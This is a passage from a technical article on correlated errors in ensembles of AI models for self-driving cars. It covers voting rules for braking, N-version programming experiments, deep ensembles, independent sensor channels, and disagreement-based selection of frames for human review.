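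| Number of models | Independent errors | All fail together on 1 per cent of inputs | Same correlation, but no input misleads most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% | 1.8% |
| 25 | Almost 0 | 1.00% | 0.04% |

The ensemble with difficult inputs does worse with three or five models but far better with 25. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of research on correlated votes, reports more generally that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy. A developer therefore has to measure how often most of the models fail together as well as the correlation between pairs.

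Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the limit for shared causes that vary by degree. In their model, an agent errs when a hidden score crosses a threshold, and part of that score is common to all the agents. The error rate of an unlimited majority is then

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 1 per cent, the same as when all the models fail together on 1 per cent of inputs.

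A majority vote can be wrong more often than the models that take part in it. If three models are each wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and every mistake is shared by exactly two of them, the majority is wrong on 7.5 per cent. Theisen, Kim and colleagues, in *When are ensembles really effective?*, describe the worst case, in which the majority is wrong twice as often as the average member. They consider such ensembles pathological and found none in their tests on image and text data, so this possibility matters less in practice than failures the models share.

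### Braking on one vote or two

A majority vote gives a missed obstacle and a false alarm the same weight, but the harm they cause on the road can differ greatly. Suppose three independent models each miss 5 per cent of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 2 per cent of clear scenes. If the car brakes whenever any model reports an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that all three miss, which is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. But it also brakes whenever any model raises a false alarm, which happens in 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, of clear scenes.

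| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed | False alarms in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Its only model reports an obstacle | 5% | 2% |
| Any of three models reports one | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three report one | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| All three report one | 14.3% | 0.0008% |

At ten checks a second, an hour on a clear road would produce about 2,100 false alarms under the any-alarm rule and 43 under majority voting. Software can ignore alarms that last only a frame or two, but this delays braking for real obstacles. Uber's software had a one-second delay in Tempe because the company feared false alarms.

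The better rule depends on how common obstacles are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one check in 1,000 involves an obstacle, the any-alarm rule has the lower expected harm only if a miss is at least 8,100 times as harmful as a false alarm. A fatal miss may well be that much worse, but a false alarm can also kill if it causes a lorry to hit the car from behind. Estimates of harm should therefore account for the car's speed and the traffic behind it.

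Shared misses weaken the any-alarm rule most, although it seemed the safest. If all three models miss the same 1 per cent of obstacles, and each still misses 5 per cent overall, majority voting misses 1.47 per cent instead of 0.73 per cent, about twice as many. The any-alarm rule misses 1.01 per cent instead of 0.0125 per cent, about 80 times as many. If false alarms are still independent, a miss would have to be about 12,400 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the any-alarm rule. Li and Hai prove that correlation also makes the opposite rule, which requires every model to agree, less effective at preventing false alarms.

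They used 174,384 votes from 28 language models to test ways of choosing a voting rule on four yes-or-no tasks, including checking facts and computer code. They estimated error rates and correlations on half the items, then scored the chosen rules on the other half. Setting the required number of votes according to the losses assigned to a wrong yes and a wrong no reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Accounting for shared errors reduced it further to 50.77 and changed the chosen rule in about 41 per cent of cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the losses from each type of error, which requires no estimate of correlation. These gains may differ in size for models that detect obstacles.

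A developer can also use different rules for different actions. The car might ease off the accelerator when one model detects an obstacle and brake hard only when two do. A false alarm from one model would then slow the car without making it brake hard, and if the obstacle was real, the car would already be moving more slowly.

### Plans that should not be averaged

Averaging works for distances because a value between two reasonable estimates is usually reasonable too. This isn't true of paths round an obstacle. If one model plans to pass 2 metres to the left of the obstacle's centre and another plans to pass 2 metres to the right, the average path runs into the obstacle. Giving the left-hand plan 60 per cent of the weight moves the path only 0.4 metres to the left, so the car would still hit anything as wide as itself.

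The formula for squared error doesn't reflect this danger. Suppose a human driver passed on the left, and the developer scores plans by their squared distance from the driver's path. The left-hand plan scores 0 and the right-hand plan 16, for an average of 8. The averaged plan is 2 metres off and scores 4, which is half the two models' average error and consistent with the formula, but it is the only plan that hits the obstacle.

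Even a single network, if trained to minimise squared error, will learn a path down the middle when half the drivers in its training data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Developers can avoid this by having each model output several complete paths with a probability for each. The software can then average the probabilities across the models and choose one path. It also needs a rule for near ties, because if it chooses again ten times a second, the car could swerve from side to side. It could keep to its first choice unless new evidence clearly favours the other, or slow the car while it decides. A separate program should still check the chosen path for collisions, since all the models may have missed the same obstacle.

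Averaging can also fail for detected objects. If one detector draws a box around a pedestrian on the left and another draws one around a pedestrian on the right, averaging the boxes puts a box in the empty space between them. Before averaging, the software must work out which boxes show the same object, and it must keep any box that only one detector finds as a separate candidate.

### The cost of running several models

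Five networks of equal size need about five times the computing and memory of one, unless they share parts. Sharing the early layers reduces this, but an error in those layers affects every member of the ensemble.

The delay depends on whether the networks run one after another or at the same time. Assuming each takes 50 milliseconds, five in sequence take 250. A car at 65 mph travels almost 6 metres in the extra 200 milliseconds. Running the networks in parallel avoids most of this delay but needs more hardware and power, and the software still has to wait for the slowest network if it uses every output. If each network independently misses its deadline on 1 per cent of frames, at least one of five will be late on 4.9 per cent. The developer has to decide whether to wait or combine the outputs that have arrived, and test that choice as part of the voting rule.

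It is not clear whether an ensemble makes better use of this computing than one larger model. Theisen and colleagues cite studies in which a single larger network did as well as several smaller ones. Wood and colleagues cite one in which ensembles reached the same performance with less computing. In their own experiments, Theisen and colleagues found that ensembles of networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly gained less than ensembles of decision trees.

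They also offer a way to estimate the gain before training many more models. The developer divides the rate at which two models disagree by their average error rate. Under a mild condition, which held throughout their tests, this ratio is an upper limit on the share of errors that majority voting can remove. If models are wrong on 5 per cent of inputs but disagree on only 1 per cent, the ratio is 0.2, so voting can reduce the error rate to 4 per cent at best. The developer needs to calculate the ratio separately for dangerous scenes, because models may disagree often on harmless inputs and rarely on the ones they all get wrong.

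An ensemble that is too slow to use in the car can still run on recorded drives, where a delay of a few seconds does no harm. Developers can use it to check labels and look for errors in the smaller model that drives the car.

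## Evidence that models and programs fail on the same inputs

Engineers debated shared errors in ordinary software long before cars used neural networks. Aircraft often have several copies of the same computer, because parts wear out at different times and the working copies can outvote a broken one. Voting doesn't catch mistakes in the program, because every copy runs the same one. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the finished versions vote. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a project led by NASA, warns that redundant hardware works because physical wear affects each copy independently, and that design mistakes may not occur independently.

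### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students used the same specification but worked separately. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 yes-or-no values, and it failed on that input if any value was wrong.

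Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007, or 700 inputs in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment and its successors. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.00004 for three programs voting together, about a seventeenth of the rate for one program. That is about 40 failures per million inputs, compared with about one if the programs had failed independently. The estimate for independent programs comes from the 127 joint failures expected among all 27 programs. Those programs form 351 pairs, so each pair would average 0.36 joint failures,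 and a group of three programs contains three pairs.

### Why some inputs defeat many programs

Eckhardt and Lee had given a mathematical reason to expect this in 1985. Programmers can work entirely separately and still find the same inputs hard. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is then the failure rate of a typical program. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the rate at which both fail is

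E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is the rate expected under independence. The second is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs each cause one program in ten to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A typical program then fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Stricter rules against communication between the programmers would not lower this rate, because they did not copy each other's work.

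Littlewood and Miller later extended the formula to programs written by two different methods, A and B:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A developer who wants this needs to find methods with different weaknesses, and using separate teams is not enough to produce them.

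### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested careless programming. They said that the programmers were students working without a prescribed development method, and that an acceptance test of 200 inputs was far too short. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 inputs were meant to weed out unusable programs after the students had done their own testing. Their programs' average failure rate was also much lower than in one of the UCLA experiments (0.0007 against 0.27), though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. More testing might not have helped. In an experiment with eight versions of a program, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures, perhaps because people who design tests overlook the same cases as people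 who write programs.

The critics also said that their own results differed. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, the team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical. But the number of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. In the 1986 experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, caused failures on the same inputs. The NASA-led project provides better evidence. It used a method close to UCLA's to produce 20 programs, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. On 921,000 inputs, those programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

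A fairer complaint was that the programming problem was small, since a solution took only a few hundred lines. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's flight-control program was also small, and that its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. They claimed only that the versions of the program they studied did not fail independently. They advised that, until there was more evidence, crucial systems should not rely on N-version programming if their reliability analysis assumed independent failures.

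Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that voting gives a wrong result only if several versions make the same mistake. If three versions give three different wrong answers, the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson reply that a system with no answer has also failed. The objection matters more for cars than for the original experiment, because a car that can pull over safely when its models disagree benefits when their mistakes differ. But if the question is whether there is an obstacle ahead, two wrong models must give the same answer.

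### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and correct programs. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200-input test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

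Using a different programming language hardly helped. Shape of Code reports that at least two programs in the same language failed on 426 inputs for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Joint failures occurred on only 429 inputs in all, so on at least 416 of them, two or more programs failed in each language.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful. Their averages suggest that most of the benefit came from removing failures that happened to only one program. If the same number of programs failed on each of the 429 inputs that caused shared failures, that number must have been about 18 of the 48 to produce an average of 131. About 7,600 failures were then shared, and about 11,000 happened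 to one program while all the others were right. Voting removes all 11,000, but it reduces the shared failures only from about 159 per program to 131.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. For perception models, the labels serve as the specification, so an ambiguous labelling rule could cause similar errors in every model in a car.

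Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models attempt 224 programming-contest problems, which have precise specifications, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached roughly 0.95. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the gain expected from independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of languages or prompts.

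### Neural networks trained separately

Researchers usually build an ensemble of neural networks by training the same design several times on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples each time. They call the result a deep ensemble. Supporters claimed that it would be more accurate and also safer, because it would express more uncertainty about unfamiliar images and perform better on them.

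Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether one larger network could do what an ensemble does. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection. They took 215 existing networks, trained others in sets of five, and combined these four at a time into ensembles. The unfamiliar images were photographs from other collections and pictures with added blur or fog.

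Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble of four networks and a single wider network both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10, whose photographs were like those they were trained on, and 0.210 on newly collected photographs of the same classes. The Brier score is the squared distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on the same images. For each image, the researchers calculated how much each of them improved on one of the ensemble's members. The correlation between these improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs.

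Ensembles were also not especially robust. A single network's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones fairly well, and the relationship was almost the same for ensembles. Ensembles that mixed different network designs did no better. Averaging improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, but only to the level expected of any network that was equally accurate on familiar ones.

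The ensemble members disagreed more about unfamiliar images, but each member was also less certain about those images. When the researchers compared images with the same average uncertainty, the extra disagreement almost disappeared.

Abe and colleagues still regard an ensemble as a reliable way to improve on a single network, since training one large network to match the ensemble is not always easy. Their results are for classifying whole photographs, a simpler task than finding a half-hidden pedestrian in a street scene.

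### Why large networks gain less

Theisen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on what voting can gain, using the same ratio of disagreement to average error that sets the upper limit. For yes-or-no questions, under the same mild condition, the fraction of the members' average error that voting removes is at least the ratio minus 1. If the average error rate is 4 per cent and members disagree on 6 per cent of inputs, the ratio is 1.5, so voting removes at least half of the errors. When the ratio is below 1, the lower limit does not guarantee any improvement.

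Networks that fit their training data perfectly usually had lower ratios, and in the tests with photographs, every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of such networks. The researchers also adapted 25 copies of BERT, a language model, to seven tasks. The copies had first been trained from separate random starts, yet their ratio was below 1 on all seven tasks. Carmakers that adapt a large general model to a small set of driving examples may well get similarly small gains from ensembles.

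Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss offer an explanation in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024). They analyse a simplified network in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights in the last. If the network has more adjustable weights than training examples, it can fit every example exactly. Separately trained copies then give the same answers on the training examples and differ only on other inputs, because their first layers are different. The average prediction of infinitely many copies equals that of one infinitely wide network at every input. A finite ensemble quickly approaches a single network with the same total number of adjustable weights.

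The result is exact only without a penalty on large weights, and approximate with a small one. The proof doesn't directly cover the networks in cars, because all their layers are trained. But the result agrees with Abe and colleagues' empirical finding that disagreement among the copies mostly shows how much a larger network would improve.

### Forcing networks to disagree

If separately trained networks are too similar, the obvious remedy is to reward them for disagreeing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tried this with 574 ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, using four measures of disagreement and four image datasets. They varied how strongly training rewarded or penalised disagreement.

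| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding disagreement | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Penalising disagreement | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks classified 71.5 per cent of images correctly after ordinary training and 70.2 per cent after training that strongly rewarded disagreement between the networks.

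Rewarding networks for disagreeing pushes their predictions apart even when those predictions are correct. Suppose four networks each give a probability of 0.98 that a figure is a pedestrian. They can't disagree much unless at least one gives a lower probability. If one drops to 0.30, the average falls to 0.81, which makes the ensemble less confident in a correct answer. Large networks are usually confident and correct, so the reward can weaken many correct predictions. Small networks make more mistakes that disagreement could help correct.

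Distance estimation differs from classification because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that encouraging disagreement could benefit large networks on tasks of this kind, and that the harm was limited to classification.

Developers can also train an ensemble's members together to make their average as accurate as possible. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why this tends to fail. Suppose two networks both estimate that the car ahead is 40 metres away. If one adds 5 metres to all its estimates and the other subtracts 5, their average stays the same. The networks now disagree more, but their disagreement corrects no errors. It also makes the system fragile, because if one network misses its deadline, the other's estimate will be 5 metres off.

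Mixing network designs avoids these problems, but the benefit is small. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,400 ensembles of four networks, mostly by combining different designs with similar accuracy. These performed slightly better than four networks of one equally accurate design. Choosing more accurate networks helped far more, even though the best networks gave nearly identical answers. This is awkward for safety engineers, because the ensemble with the lowest error rate may also be the one whose members share the most of their remaining errors.

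### When every network learns the same shortcut

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. If nearly all the labelled pedestrians are on pavements or crosswalks, a network may rely partly on the surroundings to identify a pedestrian. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested whether an ensemble protects against such shortcuts.

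Hidayat placed handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so a network could learn to recognise the background instead of the digit. This shortcut was easier to learn when each set had fewer backgrounds. In the test, he swapped the sets so that each digit appeared on backgrounds that had been paired with a different digit in training.

| Backgrounds per digit | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of eight networks |
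|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | Above 91% | Little better |

With eight backgrounds, the ensemble chose the digit associated with the background 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.9 per cent for one network. Most of the improvement came from adding the second network. Some networks evidently relied on the background more than others did, so averaging could cancel part of the error. With four backgrounds, nearly every network learned the shortcut, so adding more networks helped little.

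The benefit also depended on the loss function used in training. With another common one, the largest gain was 5.3 percentage points instead of 17.1. Larger networks did worse at eight backgrounds, with accuracies of 13.0 and 26.6 per cent, probably because they could memorise more backgrounds. Yet at 16 backgrounds, one larger network beat a pair of smaller ones of about the same total size by 25 points. The experiment used artificial images and a single training recipe, so the percentages do not apply to driving. But it adds to the earlier work on large networks by showing that an ensemble can correct a shortcut that some of its members have learned, though it helps very little when they have all learned it.

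### Errors shared by competing language models

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company or with the same design, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

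In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are after correcting for accuracy, since two very good models will agree on most questions by being right. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. When one model graded the answers of others, it favoured models that resembled it. A developer who has one model check another's driving could face the same bias.

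The 60 per cent figure has no direct equivalent for detectors that answer yes or no, because two such detectors always agree when both are wrong. Two companies' detectors might also be less alike than two language models, because each driving company collects its own recordings, whereas language models learn from much the same public text. However, the models in one car usually come from one company, which trains them on the same roads under the same labelling guideline. The language models shared errors despite having different developers, and the models in one car usually do not have even that difference.

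### What makes errors less alike

Training two models on different parts of the data is the easiest way to make them differ, but each model then has less to learn from. Abe and colleagues report that large networks usually lose more from the split than the ensemble gains. The models' errors can still be correlated, because the models share a labelling guideline or because some scenes are hard to see.

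Different sensors are more likely to produce the negative covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula. A camera needs outside light, so darkness and glare affect it. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but fog and spray scatter that light. Radar passes through fog well, but it gives a coarse picture and can have trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or a sign.

Suppose a camera model and a lidar model each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians. Each misses 9.1 per cent in the tenth of scenes that are hardest for it and 0.1 per cent in the rest, and within each kind of scene their misses are independent. If the same scenes are hard for both, both models miss the same pedestrian 0.083 per cent of the time, about eight times the 0.01 per cent that independence overall would predict. If darkness is hard for the camera and spray is hard for the lidar, the joint rate falls to 0.0019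 per cent, about a fifth of the independent rate, but only if darkness and spray never coincide, as they do on wet nights.

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving each network a different flat view of the same three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than separate training data did, but not enough for a developer to test each network separately and multiply the error rates. Because the experiment used digits, it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for real cameras and radar.

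Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has promoted a design called True Redundancy, in which one channel uses only cameras and another uses only radar and lidar. The company has argued that because the channels are nearly independent, each needs far less testing than the complete system would. The design is sensible, but the reduction in testing depends on that assumed independence.

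If the target is one joint failure in 100 million hours and the channels are independent, each may fail once in 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, a developer could show this with 30,000 failure-free hours per channel, whereas demonstrating the joint rate directly would take 300 million hours. But if one hour in a million brings conditions that make both channels fail, the system fails about 100 times as often as the target allows. A test of 30,000 hours has a 97 per cent chance of containing no such hour. Butler and Finelli likewise conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish independence and the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

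A developer can still detect strong dependence with a modest test. Nogueira and colleagues calculate the expected number of shared failures by multiplying the two failure counts and dividing by the number of tests. Suppose a camera channel misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians and a lidar channel misses 300. If the misses are unrelated, both channels should miss the same pedestrian in about 200 × 300 / 10,000 = 6 cases, with a standard deviation of 2.4. A count of 40 would clearly show dependence. Separate calculations for day and night can reveal the cause, but the total number of shared misses determines how much the second channel protects people.

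This test needs labels that don't depend on either channel. If a program prepares the labels from the same camera and lidar data, a pedestrian whom both channels miss may be missing from the labels too, and the channels will look more independent than they are. People would have to search the recordings or use another source, such as a survey vehicle or a roadside camera.

Separate sensors can also feed the same faulty software. In Tempe, the sensors detected the woman, but the software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Two channels that share a map, a clock or a prediction model can likewise fail together.

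Models trained for different tasks may share fewer assumptions. One network can classify objects while another only estimates which parts of the road are free to drive on. The second could detect an overturned trailer even if it matches none of the classes the first has learned. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here measured how much using different tasks reduces joint failures in driving.

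### A simple checker with written rules

A checker can also use rules that engineers write by hand. Software designers have long used a related method, the recovery block, which runs an acceptance test on a program's result and switches to another program if the result fails. For a car, the rule might be to brake whenever lidar detects something solid in the car's path within stopping distance, however the networks classify it. Such a rule isn't trained on labels, so it can't inherit their errors, and engineers can examine it line by line.

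In Tempe, according to the NTSB, the software placed the woman fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph. The car was then about 22 metres from her. If a rule had triggered full braking at that moment, slowing the car by 7 metres per second each second, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39. To stop in time, the rule would have had to react before she was in the path. That requires predicting where she was going, which the main software got wrong. The rule could use a cruder prediction, such as assuming that anything moving towards the lane will keep moving, but it would then brake more often for people who stop at the kerb.

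Spray, exhaust fumes and blowing leaves can look solid to lidar, so engineers have to decide which measurements to ignore, and may exclude a real obstacle by mistake. If the same team writes the checker and the labelling guideline, it may make the same assumption in both. Many driving rules also depend on recognising something first. For example, the car can't follow a rule to obey a police officer's hand signals if the network fails to recognise the officer.

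## Using disagreement between models to choose what people review

A developer can also run an ensemble on recorded drives to choose which frames people should label. If two models give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, and a person can say which. Choosing frames this way is a form of active learning, in which a model helps select its own training examples.

The developer first trains several models on frames that people have labelled. The models then process a large store of unlabelled driving data, and a program scores each frame by how much their answers differ. People label the highest-scoring frames, the developer retrains the models with the new labels, and the cycle repeats. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of this kind at the chipmaker NVIDIA.

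### Scoring the disagreement

For a yes-or-no question, the simplest score is the vote split. With five models, a 3–2 vote shows more disagreement than a 4–1 vote.

Votes ignore how confident each model is. If the models output probabilities, a program can average them and calculate the entropy of the average, p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Four models may average 0.5 because the figure is too blurred to identify and they all give 0.5, or because two give 0.95 and the other two give 0.05. The entropy of the average is 1 in both cases. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of the average. It is 0 for the blurred figure and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 when the models disagree.

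For boxes that show the same object, the program can measure how much their positions, sizes or distances vary. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a study from Waymo, used the variance of five detectors' confidence scores and counted a missed object as 0. If four detectors report a lorry with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the variance is 0.13. If all five miss it, there is no box to score.

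A frame usually contains several objects, so the program has to combine their scores. Taking the maximum means one odd patch of pixels can put a frame at the top of the list, while taking the average can rank a frame with many slightly doubtful objects above one with a single very doubtful pedestrian. Consecutive video frames also tend to get similar scores, so people may label the same scene many times. When Haussmann and colleagues also required the chosen frames to differ from one another, their detector scored up to 71.3 on a version of mAP, compared with 70.4 for the top-scoring frames and 69.7 for random ones.

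### Results in driving

NVIDIA's main test concerned people and bicycles at night, which were rare in its training set of 850,000 images. Eight models scored two million night-time images, and the researchers took the top 19,000, alternating between the two classes. Experts chose another 19,000 by hand. The labelling times for the two sets were within 5 per cent of each other. The researchers kept a tenth of each set for testing and trained on the rest.

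| Test images | Class | Gain from the experts' choice | Gain from the models' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both sets | Bicycles | 1.36 | 5.94 |
| From both sets | People | 0.74 | 3.28 |
| From the experts' set only | Bicycles | 2.28 | 3.18 |
| From the experts' set only | People | 1.28 | 1.35 |

The paper claims an improvement up to four times as large, based on the first two rows, where the models had chosen half of the test images. On the experts' images, the models' choice was 1.4 times as good for bicycles and barely better for people. Those images may in turn favour the experts, so a random sample of night-time driving would have been a fairer test.

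Sets with the same number of images can also take different amounts of work to label. In an earlier experiment by the same team, images chosen by mutual information gave a score of 75.3, compared with 73.4 for random images, but they had 29 per cent more boxes to draw.

More recent work confirms that selecting images reduces the number people need to label, but it doesn't show that the selection requires an ensemble. In *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) used 45 per cent of the images in KITTI and BDD100K and came close to the accuracy of training on all of them. Their best method used the entropy of one detector's predictions, after correcting its confidence and giving rare classes more weight. Plain entropy also beat scores based on Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates an ensemble with less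 computation by running one network several times with random parts switched off. This fits the finding of Abe and colleagues that disagreement adds little information beyond the average uncertainty of the individual models.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also ranked five selection methods on 100 random subsets of each dataset's validation images, which they had kept out of training. Some subsets reversed the ranking completely. The researchers warn that a difference of 1 per cent in mAP, typical of comparisons between the best methods, may mean nothing.

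### A million frames

The five models in the earlier example all fail together on 1 per cent of inputs, and each errs independently on 4.04 per cent of the rest. If they classify a million frames by whether each contains a pedestrian, all five fail together on 10,000. On the other 990,000, all five are right 0.9596⁵, or 81.4 per cent, of the time, so they disagree on the remaining 18.6 per cent, about 184,000 frames.

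| Vote | Frames | Frames where the majority is wrong | Reviews needed to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 14,900 | 601 | 25 |
| 4–1 | 169,600 | 13 | 13,000 |
| 5–0 | 815,500 | 10,000 | 82 |

If people review every frame on which the models disagree, they will find all 614 frames where the majority is wrong, almost all of which are 3–2 votes. They will miss the 10,000 frames on which all five models are wrong, so the 184,000 reviews will reduce the number of wrong answers only from about 10,600 to 10,000.

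The new labels can still improve the individual models, since at least one model was wrong on every flagged frame. But the developer may overestimate the improvement. Suppose retraining cuts each model's independent errors from 4.04 to 2 per cent and leaves the shared errors unchanged. Flagged frames fall by almost half, to about 95,000, while wrong majority answers fall by only 5 per cent.

### Auditing the frames on which the models agree

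To find shared errors, people have to review some of the frames that the models agree on. The models are wrong on 10,000 of those 815,500 frames, or 1.2 per cent, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 37 errors. From that sample, the developer could estimate that the models share about 10,000 errors, give or take 3,200.

This works only if the reviewers don't make the same mistake as the models, as they may if they follow the same faulty labelling guideline.

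The audit corrects only 37 of the 10,000 errors, but it can show what the errors have in common. If 30 of the 37 involve people beside parked lorries in heavy spray, the developer can search the recordings for similar scenes and have people check those.

Other kinds of score can also pick out errors that the models agree on. Jiang and colleagues trained a second program to estimate how unusual each detected object was, using the detector's internal description of it. An oddly shaped trailer can get a high score even if every detector is confident about it. Zhang and Gong (*Generative Verification*, 2026) had a separate model identify the object inside each predicted box without seeing the detector's confidence, so confident mistakes ranked first for review. This beat ensembles and other methods by about one point of mAP50 per round on COCO's everyday photographs, but they did not test it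 on driving. Neither method can find a pedestrian whom every detector missed, because both examine only what a detector has reported, but a person searching a random frame can.

### Dividing the review budget

Reviewing flagged frames finds more errors per hour at first and provides better training examples, while reviewing random frames shows how many errors the models share. If the only aim were to estimate the overall error rate, the standard formula would divide the reviews in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its errors. In the example, about 95 per cent of reviews would go to the frames on which the models agree.

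Most developers want both, so it is sensible to set the size of the random audit first. The rule of three gives the number of frames needed to support a given claim, and a separate claim about a hazard such as school buses needs its own sample. The rest of the budget can go to the flagged frames, starting with those where the models' votes were closest.

A developer who used all 10,000 reviews on 3–2 votes would find about 404 wrong majorities but learn nothing about errors the models share. Using 3,000 on agreed frames and 7,000 on 3–2 votes would find 37 + 283 = 320 errors. Auditing agreed frames therefore means 84 fewer corrections, a small loss for learning that another 10,000 errors exist.

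With more than about 18,000 reviews, the developer could complete the audit and review every 3–2 vote. Further reviews would find more wrong majorities among the agreed frames (1 in 82) than among the 4–1 votes (1 in 13,000). Real developers don't know these rates beforehand, so they should also review a small random sample of the 4–1 votes, then adjust how they divide reviews between the groups after each round.

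Frames on which the models agree are less useful for training than frames on which they disagree. Haussmann and colleagues found that training on an equal mix of the highest- and lowest-scoring images gave a score of 74.0, compared with 75.3 for the highest-scoring images alone. This is a reason to keep the audit small, but the developer still needs it for measurement. The developer should also draw a fresh sample each round, because frames already used for training can no longer give a fair estimate.

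### Ambiguous frames

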